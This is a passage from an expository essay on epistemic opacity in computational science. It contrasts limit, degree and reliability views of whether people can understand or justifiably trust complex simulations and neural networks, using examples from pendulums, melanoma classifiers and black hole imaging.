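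The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville turned this kind of doubt into a general claim. In 1982 he wrote that observers "whiten" a black box when they arrive at a description of it that works. Nizami traces how Glanville moved from boxes that observers can whiten to boxes that they can never fully whiten. *Darkening the Black Box*, a later abstract by Glanville, calls whitening an illusion, because a box that has behaved consistently so far may not go on doing so. An observer's description can be viable, in that it has not failed yet, but the observer cannot show that it is true. For Glanville, the box and its observer also form a new whole, which is itself a black box to anyone watching both.

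Philosophers call the first part of this the problem of induction, which David Hume made famous in the eighteenth century. Past sunrises do not logically guarantee another one tomorrow. The argument is sound, but it applies to simple systems such as doorbells as much as to brains. If it were enough to make a system opaque, every system would be equally opaque, so it cannot show that complex systems have a special limit.

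A defender of the limit view can answer that in practice the doubt is far more serious for some systems than for others. People are confident that an ordinary lamp has no hidden counter because they know how lamps are made and have seen inside a few. They have no comparable grounds for limiting the number of states a brain can have. This is a better argument than Glanville's, but it makes the limit depend on how much people know about the inside of a system, and they can often learn more.

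Glanville's second argument was based on the limits of computation. In the 1960s the physicist Hans Bremermann estimated that a gram of matter can process at most about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could then have processed about 10⁹³ bits. Even quite small systems have more combinations than that. A 20-by-20 grid of lamps, each on or off, has 2⁴⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹²⁰. A class of 30 pupils has 10²⁷⁰ if each brain has a billion states. Glanville inferred that nobody could have enough states available to control such a system, and that teachers and designers should stop trying to keep strict control of what they work with.

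Thomas Fischer, one of the builders of the remake, objects to this inference in *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* (Fischer, 2018), arguing that Glanville confuses controlling a system with running through all its states. Running through every position of a Rubik's Cube at one turn a second would take about 100 times the age of the universe, but skilled players solve the cube in well under 100 moves. A computer screen can show vastly more pictures than the square of lamps, yet an ordinary laptop controls what it shows 60 times a second. Fischer still agrees that teachers should not seek total control over their pupils, but for ethical reasons.

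His criticism is about control and does not directly refute von Foerster, because a cube player knows how the cube turns, whereas the students had to discover how the box worked. But von Foerster made a similar mistake when he used the number of possibilities to measure the work required. Testing every possibility can be infeasible. By figures that Fischer cites, 194 variables with three values each are enough to approach Bremermann's limit. People avoid such exhaustive testing by using what they know about a system's structure. Eight light switches in a lecture hall have 256 possible settings, but if each switch controls its own group of lights, a lecturer can learn the whole arrangement by flicking each switch once.

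### What a model leaves out

The South African philosopher Paul Cilliers argued that we cannot know complex systems completely, even when we can look inside them. In *Why We Cannot Know Complex Things Completely* (2002) and other writings, he starts from two common features of complex systems: small causes can have large effects, and the system constantly exchanges energy, matter or information with its surroundings. A complete model would have to be as complex as the system and include its surroundings too. People therefore use simpler models, which always leave something out. Because small causes can have large effects, nobody can be sure beforehand that the omissions are unimportant.

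An epidemic model, for example, may assume that everyone in a town is equally likely to meet everyone else. The model may be good enough for years, then fail when one infected guest goes to a large wedding. The modellers could have included the wedding if they had known it would matter, but they would have had to pick it out from thousands of events that didn't matter. Cilliers thought that this makes knowledge of complex systems provisional, and that people who use a model share responsibility for what it ignores. He still thought that some models are better than others.

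Some simplifications, however, are provably safe. Ashby's example is the rule that the product of two whole numbers is odd if both are odd, and even otherwise. The rule leaves out almost everything about the numbers, but nothing it leaves out could make it fail. Ashby describes such knowledge as partial but complete in itself.

He also shows how an observer can discover that a simplification has gone too far. A machine with five states might change as follows: a goes to e, b stays at b, c goes to a, d goes to b, and e stays at e. An observer who cannot tell a from d, or b from e, sees only three states but can still predict every change, because a and d both lead to the pair b and e, and the machine then stays in that pair. Another observer lumps a, b and c together as P, and d and e as Q. For this observer, P sometimes leads to Q and sometimes back to P, for no visible reason. This unpredictability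 suggests that the grouping has hidden a difference that affects what the machine does next.

Cilliers is right that people often cannot tell beforehand which omissions from a model are harmless, but they can sometimes prove that an omission is harmless, and they can often find out afterwards. His argument is most convincing where finding out afterwards is too late, or where the decisive event is so rare that the model looks perfect until it happens. The argument is a reason to keep testing climate and epidemic models, but it doesn't measure how wrong those models are, and a model that leaves out a great deal may be accurate enough for the decision at hand. His premise that a complete model must be as complex as the system is a separate claim, and there are theorems about the length of explanations that bear on it.

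### Once the box is open

An observer can tell Ashby's two machines apart by lifting the covers and seeing a wheel in one and a coil in the other. The machine with four internal states is also easy to determine if the observer can read and set its state. The observer then sees both the output and the next state after every input, and can fill in all 16 rows of the table with 16 observations.

Seeing inside a system also makes memory less mysterious. Ashby imagines visiting a friend whose dog runs to a corner and cringes when a car goes past. The friend explains that a car hit the dog six months ago. A visitor who could examine the dog's brain closely enough would not need to know about the accident, because the brain's current state would explain the behaviour. In Ashby's view, observers appeal to a system's past when they cannot see all of its present state. Von Foerster's non-trivial machines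 are likewise unpredictable because their internal state is hidden, and an observer who can see that state can look up the machine's output in an ordinary table.

Ashby denied that a whole must have properties that nobody could predict from its parts. Ammonia and hydrogen chloride are both gases, and they form a solid when mixed. This is surprising only to someone who knows nothing else about them. Someone who knew everything about how each part responds to the others, and how the parts fit together, could in principle work out the behaviour of the whole. Ashby's book, which made the black box famous, therefore gives the limit view less support than its later readers sometimes assumed.

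One of Ashby's arguments applies even after the black box is opened. He points out that people think they can see how a bicycle works because every link between pedal and wheel is visible. But they can't see the forces that hold the metal together, so the bicycle is made up of further black boxes. Similarly, a neuroscientist who opens a skull finds cells, and each cell is itself a system known mostly from outside. This regress has no obvious end for brains, although people can repair a bicycle without following it very far.

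In an artificial neural network the regress ends quickly, because the smallest parts are multiplications and additions that people have defined completely. People who have the weights can still disagree about which description of the parts is right. The number of possible states is also a problem. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them, so nobody could write out its table even with full access to its internals. An observer has to look for rules that cover many states at once.

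Cilliers's argument still applies to what happens when people use a network, because the network's effects depend on what they ask it and what they do with the answers. The argument does not apply to the network's calculation, because anyone with the weights can copy that exactly. The copy is a model that leaves nothing out, but it is as hard to understand as the original.

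## The degree view: transparency has kinds, levels and amounts

People who hold the degree view are more interested in how someone can understand a system by leaving out most of the detail and keeping what bears on a question than in exact copies of the system. They think scientists can do this in many ways, each making the system clearer to some people for some purposes. On this view, asking whether a system is opaque is an incomplete question unless we specify to whom and for what purpose.

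### A pendulum made transparent

Humphreys conceded that changing a process can remove its opacity. San Pedro works through a case in which scientists replace a process with one that does the same job and is easier to follow.

The example is a weight swinging on a string of length L. If θ is the angle between the string and the vertical, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, the weight obeys this equation:

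d²θ/dt² + (g/L)·sin θ = 0

The sine makes the equation hard to solve with ordinary methods, so a computer works out the motion in small steps. It takes the current angle and speed, calculates how both change over, say, a thousandth of a second, and repeats. Ten minutes of swinging takes 600,000 steps, more than anyone would check by hand.

For small swings there is a shortcut, because the sine of a small angle is almost equal to the angle itself, measured in radians. At 10 degrees the angle is 0.1745 and its sine is 0.1736. If a physicist replaces sin θ with θ, the equation has a simple solution:

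θ(t) = θ₀·cos(√(g/L)·t)

Here θ₀ is the angle at which somebody lets go of the weight. This one line replaces 600,000 steps, and we can also use it to work out what would happen if things were different. With a string four times as long, each swing would take twice as long, while a heavier weight would make no difference. Susan, the super-scientist who had checked every computation, could not give answers like these.

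San Pedro concludes that simulations are not necessarily opaque. A critic could object that the physicist has stopped using a simulation rather than made one transparent. San Pedro replies that many people use "simulation" for the whole process of choosing a model, simplifying it, calculating and plotting the result. This part of the dispute is only about what to call the new method, which still lets someone who wanted to know how the pendulum moves understand it.

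San Pedro also raises a more serious objection, that the opacity has only moved from the computer to the experts. The physicist relies on expert knowledge about when the shortcut is safe, and a student who takes this on trust may be no better off than one who trusts the computer. The student can check the pendulum shortcut, because the sine of θ equals θ − θ³/6 plus much smaller terms, and at 10 degrees θ³/6 is only half a per cent of θ. A modeller's rule of thumb for clouds is harder to check, so the objection may hold there. San Pedro suggests that opacity of this kind is at least milder, since nothing in human nature seems to stop other people from learning what the experts know.

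The shortcut also reduces accuracy. A pendulum released at 10 degrees takes about 0.2 per cent longer to swing than the formula predicts, so a clock built on the formula would lose almost three minutes a day. At 90 degrees the difference is 18 per cent. San Pedro expects a similar loss of accuracy wherever scientists add approximations to make a model easier to follow.

San Pedro considers a process fully transparent if it involves only equations with exact solutions, but this can't be quite right. A pendulum's large swings have an exact solution that fits on one line, but it uses elliptic functions. Most people have no feeling for how these functions behave and would learn little from the formula. A formula's transparency depends on the reader's training as well as on its length.

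Most complex systems have no such formula, and San Pedro accepts that scientists usually cannot remove all the opacity from a simulation of one.

### Three things to know about a program

People who study a simulation of the atmosphere therefore have to settle for partial knowledge. Creel argues that they can choose which part to seek, and distinguishes three forms of transparency:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule by which a program turns inputs into outputs.
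- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and data.

A program can lack functional transparency when no person wrote the rule it follows. In genetic programming, a computer generates many small programs, tests them on a task, recombines and randomly alters parts of the best ones, and repeats the process. The final program may work well even though nobody can say what its rule is. Makeshift repairs to a climate model can also obscure its algorithm.

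A lack of structural transparency can hide coding errors, as the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to study the expansion of the universe, shows. Its scientists ran the same mathematical model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed. Cosmologists had known what the software was supposed to calculate, but not that the code calculated something slightly different.

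Even someone who understands the algorithm and every line of code may not understand a particular run. For example, when a balloon carries a telescope high into the atmosphere, cosmic rays can change a 0 in the electronics to a 1 and cause a faulty reading. To explain that reading, an engineer has to know what happened to that machine on that flight.

Creel concludes from such cases that people can have one form of transparency without the others and should seek the form their task requires. For example, software at the Large Hadron Collider keeps only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that the detectors register each second. Physicists who worry about what is being thrown away need to know the rule the software uses to select collisions, and a log of one run would not be enough.

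Methods for explaining neural networks also tend to provide one form of transparency at a time. Suppose a network reads a patient's record and predicts flu. A method called LIME queries the network with many variations on the record and fits a simple weighted sum to its predictions. It lists the few factors with the largest weights, such as sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue. Creel counts this as functional transparency for a single decision. A doctor can use such a list and may notice something odd in it, such as a toe injury that counts towards a diagnosis of short sight. But the network never calculated LIME's weighted sum, so the list doesn't much help an engineer find a fault inside the network.

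Google researchers used a different method on a network that recognises objects. They began with an image of random noise and kept changing it so that the network classed it more and more firmly as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached. The researchers suspected that every dumbbell in the training photographs had somebody holding it. Engineers can correct such a fault by retraining the network on more varied photographs, without knowing which weights to change.

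Creel classes this as run transparency because it revealed a feature of the training data. That seems a little forced, since the pictures show what the network learned in general rather than what happened on one occasion. The three forms may not divide the subject as cleanly as Creel hopes. The main point still holds, because the researchers found the likely source of a fault even though most of the network remained opaque.

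### What the model has to do with the world

All three forms concern the program, but most scientists run a program to learn about something else, such as the climate or a disease. Greif therefore separates not knowing how a model works from not knowing what it represents, a distinction that comes from the philosopher Florian Boge.

Greif compares the parts of an old-fashioned scientific model to the brushstrokes in a painting, where one stroke may stand for one branch of a tree. The basic operations of a computer are more like the letters of the alphabet. A novel and a tax form use the same letters, and a reader has to read words and sentences to find out what a text is about. Similarly, a computer adds numbers in the same way whether they stand for rainfall or wages. According to Greif, it is difficult to know what a model represents because computers can model almost anything, and simplifying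 the model will not remove this difficulty.

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, goes further and argues that people worry too much about how models work internally. In Sullivan's view, *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, is the main obstacle to understanding the phenomenon through the model.

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation illustrates this. Two kinds of coins lie scattered on a board. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this continues until no coin needs to move. The board ends up segregated, even though every coin would have stayed where only 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. Anybody can see from this how mild preferences *could* divide a town, without following each coin's path or knowing which programming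 language a simulation uses. But the model could not show that mild preferences *had* divided any real town. That required evidence about real people, which researchers gathered only years later and which was limited.

Sullivan applies the same reasoning to Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the records of about 700,000 patients. It predicts 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia, and one of its makers has admitted that they don't know how it works. Its success shows that medical records contain enough information to predict schizophrenia better than earlier methods could, but it does not explain why a particular patient develops the illness. Sullivan thinks that studying the exact weights would not explain this either, because researchers would still lack evidence that the patterns in the network correspond to causes of the disease.

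Schelling's board shows that a transparent model can leave the world unexplained. It is less convincing as evidence that a model's inner workings hardly matter, because everyone who uses the board knows the rule for moving the coins. Sullivan grants that someone who saw only mixed boards going in and segregated boards coming out would learn very little. Researchers need to know what the patterns in Deep Patient are before they can check whether those patterns match the causes of schizophrenia. Sullivan thinks that indirect tests can often reveal enough, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that most affect the output. That makes it more plausible that the inner workings hardly matter, but such tests themselves increase transparency.

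Alternatively, perhaps scientists should not expect explanations from these networks. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026) treats them as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without representing what produces it. Kepler's laws described planetary orbits in this way for decades before Newton explained them.

### One classifier and three people

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, makes the word "relevant" in Humphreys's definitions more precise. An element of a system is relevant to a person who can cite it to explain what the system does. Different people can use different elements, so a system may be transparent to one person and opaque to another. Zednik takes four questions from the neuroscientist David Marr, about what a system does, why and how it does it, and where in the machine this happens. People in different roles ask different questions.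 A bank clerk who uses software to assess loans needs to know what to type in and which number to pass on, whereas the engineer who maintains the software needs to know what happens in between.

Suppose a network estimates from a photograph the probability that a mole is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It gives one patient's mole a probability of 0.8, and a laboratory later finds that the mole was harmless.

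The **developer** wants to know what to repair. Doctors often put a ruler next to a mole that worries them, so perhaps many of the cancers in the training photographs had rulers beside them. The developer paints out the ruler in this patient's photograph, and the estimate falls to 0.3. Adding rulers to photographs of 500 harmless moles raises the estimate for most of them. The developer now has good evidence of the fault and can retrain the network on photographs without rulers. The repair may not require looking inside the network to find out which neurons respond to rulers.

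The doctor had to decide whether to cut out the mole before anyone knew it was harmless. A list of the model's weights would have been useless. The doctor needed to know whether the estimate depended on features that dermatologists associate with melanoma, such as an irregular border, and whether the training photographs included skin like this patient's. Dermatologists know a lot about what melanomas look like, so they can judge such an answer far better than psychiatrists can judge the patterns in Deep Patient.

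The patient wanted to know why the software had picked out this mole and whether to agree to an operation. A sentence about the mole's border might have been enough. But a patient who suspects that the software makes more mistakes on darker skin needs results from thousands of people, because an explanation of one photograph, however detailed, can't settle the matter.

These three need different kinds of knowledge, not just different amounts. The developer knows the most about the network but may not know whether an irregular border matters medically. The ruler also makes this an easy example. If the estimate had come from thousands of faint differences in texture, with no pattern that anyone could describe, the developer might have found nothing to paint out, and the doctor's question might have had no short answer.

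### Can people always understand what they have designed?

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no computer system is wholly inscrutable, because people build such systems for a purpose. Even if nobody can follow a system's mechanism, an investigator can ask what its makers wanted it to do, which alternatives they rejected, and why they thought it was good enough to use. The investigator can also study its inputs, its outputs and what happens to the people it affects.

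The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, software that rates how likely arrested people are to be arrested again. By comparing the ratings with later arrests, reporters found that the software wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Kroll argues that opacity is often a result of choices and of who has power over whom. A company may refuse to release its records, or may train a network on whatever data it has without asking what the result should capture. Kroll thinks a company that builds a system so carelessly is guilty of malpractice and should not be able to excuse itself by calling the technology mysterious.

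This argument is a good answer to officials who say that nothing can be known about the software they use, but a weaker answer to the limit view. Knowing that a network is meant to detect melanoma, and who approved it, does not explain why it gave one mole a probability of 0.8. Kroll acknowledges that software analysis has fundamental limits and that outside tests are not guaranteed to reveal a mechanism. The argument also applies only to systems that have a designer, which excludes brains and the atmosphere.

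### How much transparency?

If transparency comes in amounts, we should be able to measure it. San Pedro leaves open whether anyone can measure degrees of opacity, and whether they could do so objectively. Counting the elements a person knows is unreliable, because the result depends on how we divide up the system. If a programmer understands nine of a program's ten modules, but the tenth contains 90 per cent of the lines, then the programmer understands 90 per cent of the modules but only 10 per cent of the lines.

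Beisbart's definition suggests measuring difficulty instead. It treats opacity as a disposition, so a method can be opaque even if nobody has tried to understand it, just as a vase can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Beisbart has in mind scientists of average ability who have set up the method and just used it for the first time. One could compare two methods by how long such scientists take to explain a typical result.

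A system with simple rules can still score high on this measure. In the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, squares on a grid switch on or off according to a few rules that take a minute to learn. Beisbart still counts simulations of it as opaque, because it is very hard to understand why particular patterns arise.

Difficulty also depends on equipment. Climate scientists can find out what different clouds would have done by changing the model and running it again. Beisbart objects that this takes too much computing time to make a simulation transparent. In a test he cites, a low-resolution version of the HadCM3 climate model needed about four hours of processor time per simulated month. At that rate, simulating a century takes 200 days. A computer a thousand times faster would take less than five hours, so a scientist could try several changes in a week. The simulation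 would then be less opaque, even though the model and the human mind were the same as before. But scientists can answer only one question with each run, and Beisbart notes that the experience they gain from many runs mostly lets them predict the direction of a change, not its size.

Ranking systems is harder if transparency has several dimensions. Suppose somebody has managed to score three programs out of ten on each of Creel's forms:

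| Program | Functional | Structural | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 5 |

Program A is at least as transparent as B in every respect, so it ranks higher whatever the task. A and C each score higher than the other in some respect, so their ranking depends on the task. A user who cares almost entirely about the algorithm will prefer C, and a programmer who has to repair the code will prefer A. Such cases would be common if the three scores varied independently and there were no ties, because one of two randomly chosen programs would score higher than the other on all three only a quarter of the time.

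Systems therefore cannot be ranked on a single scale of transparency, but it still makes sense to speak of degrees. Doctors cannot say whether a patient with a weak heart is healthier overall than one with bad lungs, but they can say whether a treatment has strengthened the heart. Similarly, researchers can show that a method has made a network more transparent in one respect. But the claim that neural networks are more opaque than climate simulations means little until somebody specifies which question about them is harder to answer.

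### When more information misleads

Dimarco (2021), in *Wishful intelligibility, black boxes, and epidemiological explanation*, argues that learning more about a system can do harm as well as good. Epidemiologists often know that one thing causes another without knowing the steps in between. Dimarco argues that filling in these steps can mislead them about how stable the cause is, meaning how well the effect persists when circumstances change, although many assume it will make the cause easier to understand and use. Dimarco calls it *wishful intelligibility* when scientists misjudge the limitations of such an explanation.

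Suppose researchers find that poor people in a city die younger than rich people, and then discover that many of the poor fall ill from dirty water. The city might lay new pipes and expect the gap to close. But poverty may also shorten lives through bad housing, dangerous work and a lack of doctors, so much of the gap could remain. The researchers correctly identified one link between poverty and early death but mistook it for the only one. Someone who knew only that poor people die younger might have made a better forecast.

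Explanations of neural networks carry a similar risk. Creel (2021) warns in *Opening the Black Box* that highlighting the parts of an input that contributed most to the output will mislead people unless they also learn why the other parts are irrelevant and why small changes to the input don't change the output. A doctor who sees a mole's border highlighted may conclude that the network recognised an irregular border, when it may have responded to a shadow there. Kroll adds that explanation software produces explanations for wrong answers too, and that people tend to believe a machine's output.

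Defenders of the degree view can reply that the people in these examples gained information but not transparency, because they did not grasp how the system produced its behaviour. That is fair, but it means nobody can measure transparency by how much information people have or how well they feel they understand. A better test is whether they can predict what will happen when something changes. The developer can smooth the border of the mole in the photograph and see within seconds whether the estimate falls, but the city cannot test its theory about water without laying the pipes, so it may be safer for a city to rely on the plain statistics.

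### Does the task define the limit away?

A stronger objection from the limit view is that if people have enough transparency whenever they can do what their task requires, they can make any system transparent enough by choosing an easier task. A patient who wants only a number from the network would face no opacity. Beisbart, who accepts that opacity has degrees, objects similarly to definitions that depend on the agent's interests, since a process should not stop being opaque to someone merely because they don't care how it works.

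One reply is that people are often not free to choose the task. A doctor who must decide whether to operate cannot choose to consider only the number. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that even if researchers' interests stay the same, they need more transparency when a wrong conclusion would do more harm. A network that sorts tumours would therefore have to meet a higher standard than one that sorts holiday photographs, even if the two had the same design and error rate.

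The other reply is that naming a task does not guarantee success at it. A doctor may in fact be unable to find out what an estimate depended on. Zednik allows that some systems may remain opaque even after people have applied the most powerful techniques. On the degree view, then, there can be limits, but each limit applies to a particular question, asked by particular people with particular means. One unanswerable question does not show, on this view, that the system as a whole is beyond human knowledge.

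Some tasks, however, demand so much knowledge that the two views nearly agree about them. The developer looking for the cause of one error could stop after finding the ruler. A regulator who wants to be sure that the network will never overlook a large melanoma has to know something about every photograph that anyone might take. Even if the photographs were only 100 dots wide and 100 high, with every dot black or white, there would be about 10³⁰¹⁰ of them. The regulator would need a general fact about the network that covered them all, and there may be none simple enough for a person to grasp. Without one, the regulator could still ask for good evidence that such errors are rare, but that is a different task from making sure they never happen.

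## The reliability view: knowledge without seeing inside

A regulator who asks only for good evidence that a network rarely misses a melanoma is already close to the reliability view. Its defenders agree with Humphreys that, for many computations, nobody can know every relevant step, but they hold that people can know the result without knowing the steps.

The idea comes from reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain it. Goldman later compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but we have no reason to expect that if a bad machine got lucky.

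### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this theory to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. On this view, a belief that results from a reliable simulation is justified, even if the person who holds it has not followed the simulation's steps.

Goldman's theory does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think science needs more than this, because otherwise it would be hard to explain why scientists work so hard to test their software. They ask researchers to give reasons for trusting the tests, though not for each step of the simulation. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* makes a similar demand of people who act on computed results, since an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

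Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. They consider the first, verification and validation, stronger than expert judgement because it depends on mathematics. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. For example, a programmer could run a pendulum simulation with small swings and compare the output with the formula. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real system to determine whether they are accurate enough for the intended use.

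Robustness analysis compares models with different structures to see which results they share. In 2010 Marco Ajelli and colleagues simulated a flu epidemic in Italy with two models. One simulated individual people, while the other divided the population into areas and moved people between them. The epidemic peaked at almost the same time in both, though it infected 5 to 10 per cent more of the population in the second. Durán and Formanek conclude that researchers are justified in believing the timing.

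That inference seems hasty, because both models started from the same initial conditions. If two models each err independently in one case out of ten, both will be wrong in only one case out of a hundred. If a shared assumption causes all their errors, both will be wrong in one case out of ten, and their agreement adds nothing to the evidence from one model alone.

The history of a technique is also evidence, since programmers tend to keep methods that have worked and drop those that have failed. Finally, experts choose a model's assumptions and judge whether its results are plausible. Durán and Formanek call expert judgement a rather weak source on its own, because it can be idiosyncratic. Yet they accept that climate science depends on it more than on validation, because data are scarce. Much of the support for a forecast of sea level in 2100 therefore comes from expert judgement.

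A belief supported in these ways is justified but not certain. Durán and Formanek cannot measure how much each source contributes, and they admit they don't know where the chain of checks ends. Evidence from testing alone can sometimes be put into numbers. If a program passes 3,000 independent tests without a serious error, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that it makes such errors in fewer than about one case in 1,000. But this holds only if future cases are like the tests.

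### Is transparency the wrong standard?

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that looking inside an algorithm is not enough to justify believing its output. One example is a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, and the network was right about 95 per cent of the time. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

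Suppose Wu and Zhang could point to the facial measurements behind each answer. Durán argues that this would explain how the network reached the answer but would not show that such measurements reveal criminality. Using the network's own functions to justify their output would be circular. The network also had no connection to what psychologists, lawyers and social scientists know about crime.

Durán therefore looks for three types of evidence: technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge in the algorithm, and scrutiny by other scientists. Wu and Zhang's network did well only on the first. Durán also defines reliability as a propensity to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, so a good record is only evidence of reliability.

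Durán is right that seeing inside a system does not by itself justify believing its output, but it can still provide evidence against that output. If a tool showed that the network relied on the curve of people's mouths, critics would have good reason to reject its outputs. Durán concedes in a footnote that supporters of explanation tools could argue this way.

### Letting an opaque network suggest where to look

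Scientists can sometimes use a network without having to justify its output. Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, in which people test it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream but still has to support it with experiments. Duede argues that scientists can safely use opaque networks as a source of ideas in the same way, as in the work on knots.

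Another of Duede's cases concerns earthquakes. In 2018 researchers divided the Earth into small tiles and trained a network to predict which tiles would have aftershocks in the year after a large earthquake. They measured its success by the chance that it would rank a tile with an aftershock above a tile without one. Guessing would give 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583, and the network scored 0.85.

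The researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not thought relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists could test a theory based on these quantities against physical principles and real earthquakes, so the theory's justification did not depend on the network.

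Duede does not extend this defence to cases where the output is itself the finding. In those cases, Duede thinks, a good record on test data does not meet the standards of most disciplines, and no one has yet established a theory of reliability that goes beyond such a record. Durán and Formanek would disagree, because they intended their four sources to go beyond it.

Mathematics has a higher standard of justification, but opaque systems can still help people meet it. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) discusses the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed a proof by having a computer check 1,834 cases. Duede and Davey argue that if a neural network with a perfect record had approved the same cases, mathematicians would have had strong evidence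 for the theorem but not mathematical knowledge of it. A formal proof would give them that knowledge if it passed a checking program that people understand, even if an opaque system wrote the proof and it was too long for anyone to read.

### Pictures of black holes

Astronomers have no proof-checker. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Juliusz Doboszewski and Jamee Elder examine the work of the Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes that together act like one the size of the Earth. The telescopes record only a small part of the signal, so many images fit the data. Programs fill the gaps with general assumptions, for example that the image is smooth.

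Astronomers used several methods to make images of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, to find out which features to trust. The results strongly favoured a ring. Bright spots on the ring changed position with the method and its settings, so the astronomers treated those positions as products of the method rather than features of the black hole.

Interpreting the images requires simulations of hot gas around a black hole. The astronomers compared their models of Sagittarius A* with 11 observational constraints, and none of the standard models met them all. Six experimental models did at first, but each failed at least one constraint in longer runs. The astronomers could not tell whether the models lacked some physics, a measurement was wrong, or the calculations were inaccurate. Doboszewski and Elder call these simulations opaque because nobody can identify which features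 account for their successes and failures. Lenhard and Winsberg said much the same of climate models.

Doboszewski and Elder are less worried about opaque neural networks, provided that people can check the results. In one project, volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images. A network trained on their work found 2,487 more possible trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. The scientists did not need to know how the network recognised a trail. But they confirmed only 68 per cent of its finds, so the reliability depended on their checks as well as on the network.

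Doboszewski and Elder hold that astronomers can use an opaque network to monitor familiar black holes if three conditions are met. The training data must cover a wide range of physical possibilities, researchers must keep track of the biases the method may introduce, and they must test it on objects they have already studied by other means. Using such a network would save time, since an image from observations made in 2018 did not appear until 2024. For new kinds of observation, the results must also agree with those of independent methods.

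A program called PRIMO shows why independence matters. It learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes how fine details correlate with coarser ones, then produced a picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that was twice as sharp as the original. Doboszewski and Elder advise against trusting the extra detail, which no other method can confirm. The main problem is that PRIMO relies on the simulations' assumptions and on a mass estimate that came partly from the earlier image of the same data, so its agreement with that image is weak evidence. Its opacity matters less, since it is not a deep neural network. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that scientists have little reason to insist on explainable networks where the conditions hold, but do need to look into the simulations of Sagittarius A*.

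### When conditions change

A good record may be weak evidence of reliability in new conditions. The first Ariane 5 rocket used navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the space the program had reserved for it, and the rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch.

A network can fail in the same way. Doboszewski and Elder describe one that used a single galaxy to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe, with an error of about 10 per cent. The network failed on galaxies from a different simulation, and its opacity made it hard to find out why.

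Even a change in the mix of cases can affect how reliable a system's results are. Suppose Wu and Zhang's network were right about 95 per cent of criminals and 95 per cent of everyone else, and the police used it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 were criminals. It would pick out 95 criminals and 495 other people, so about five out of six of those it picked out would be innocent.

Humphreys added that a few very serious errors can destroy trust in a system even if they hardly change its success rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that people can often suspend their trust instead of giving it up for good. If face recognition software fails on people wearing masks, its users can stop relying on it until the masks come off or somebody improves the software. We treat our own eyesight the same way in fog.

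This reply works for masks because people know the software measures the mouth and nose. When nobody knows which features a network uses, its users may not find out that a change matters until the network makes a mistake. They can test it under many conditions, but only the ones they think of.

Durán relies on scrutiny by other people to catch gaps that the designers overlooked. The program NarxCare wrongly marked a patient as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. A doctor who checked her history could have caught the error. Durán doubts that these safeguards cover every case, but points out that no theory of knowledge is flawless.

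### Reasons and repairs

Critics also object that knowing that a result is right is different from knowing why. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, observes that people have used the theory either to answer the problems of opacity or to avoid them. It mostly avoids them when the question is why a result is right. Its defenders can reply that a correct forecast is useful without an explanation, and that scientists can look for the explanation elsewhere, as they did with aftershocks. Doboszewski and Elder also cite Helen Meskhidze's argument that cosmologists gain understanding from networks when they use them alongside simulations whose physics they already understand. But much of the understanding then comes from the simulations.

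Artefacts are a harder problem, and Creel argues that scientists need transparency to detect them. The bright spots around Sagittarius A* show that astronomers can detect some artefacts by comparing methods, without tracing how each artefact arose. But comparison fails when every method produces the same artefact, and it doesn't show how to repair a faulty method.

### What the view concedes

Durán and Formanek agree with the limit view that many computations are essentially opaque to human beings and will stay so. They also accept that the results are not certain, since even a reliable process may produce a false one. They reject only the conclusion that people cannot know what such a process has correctly shown.

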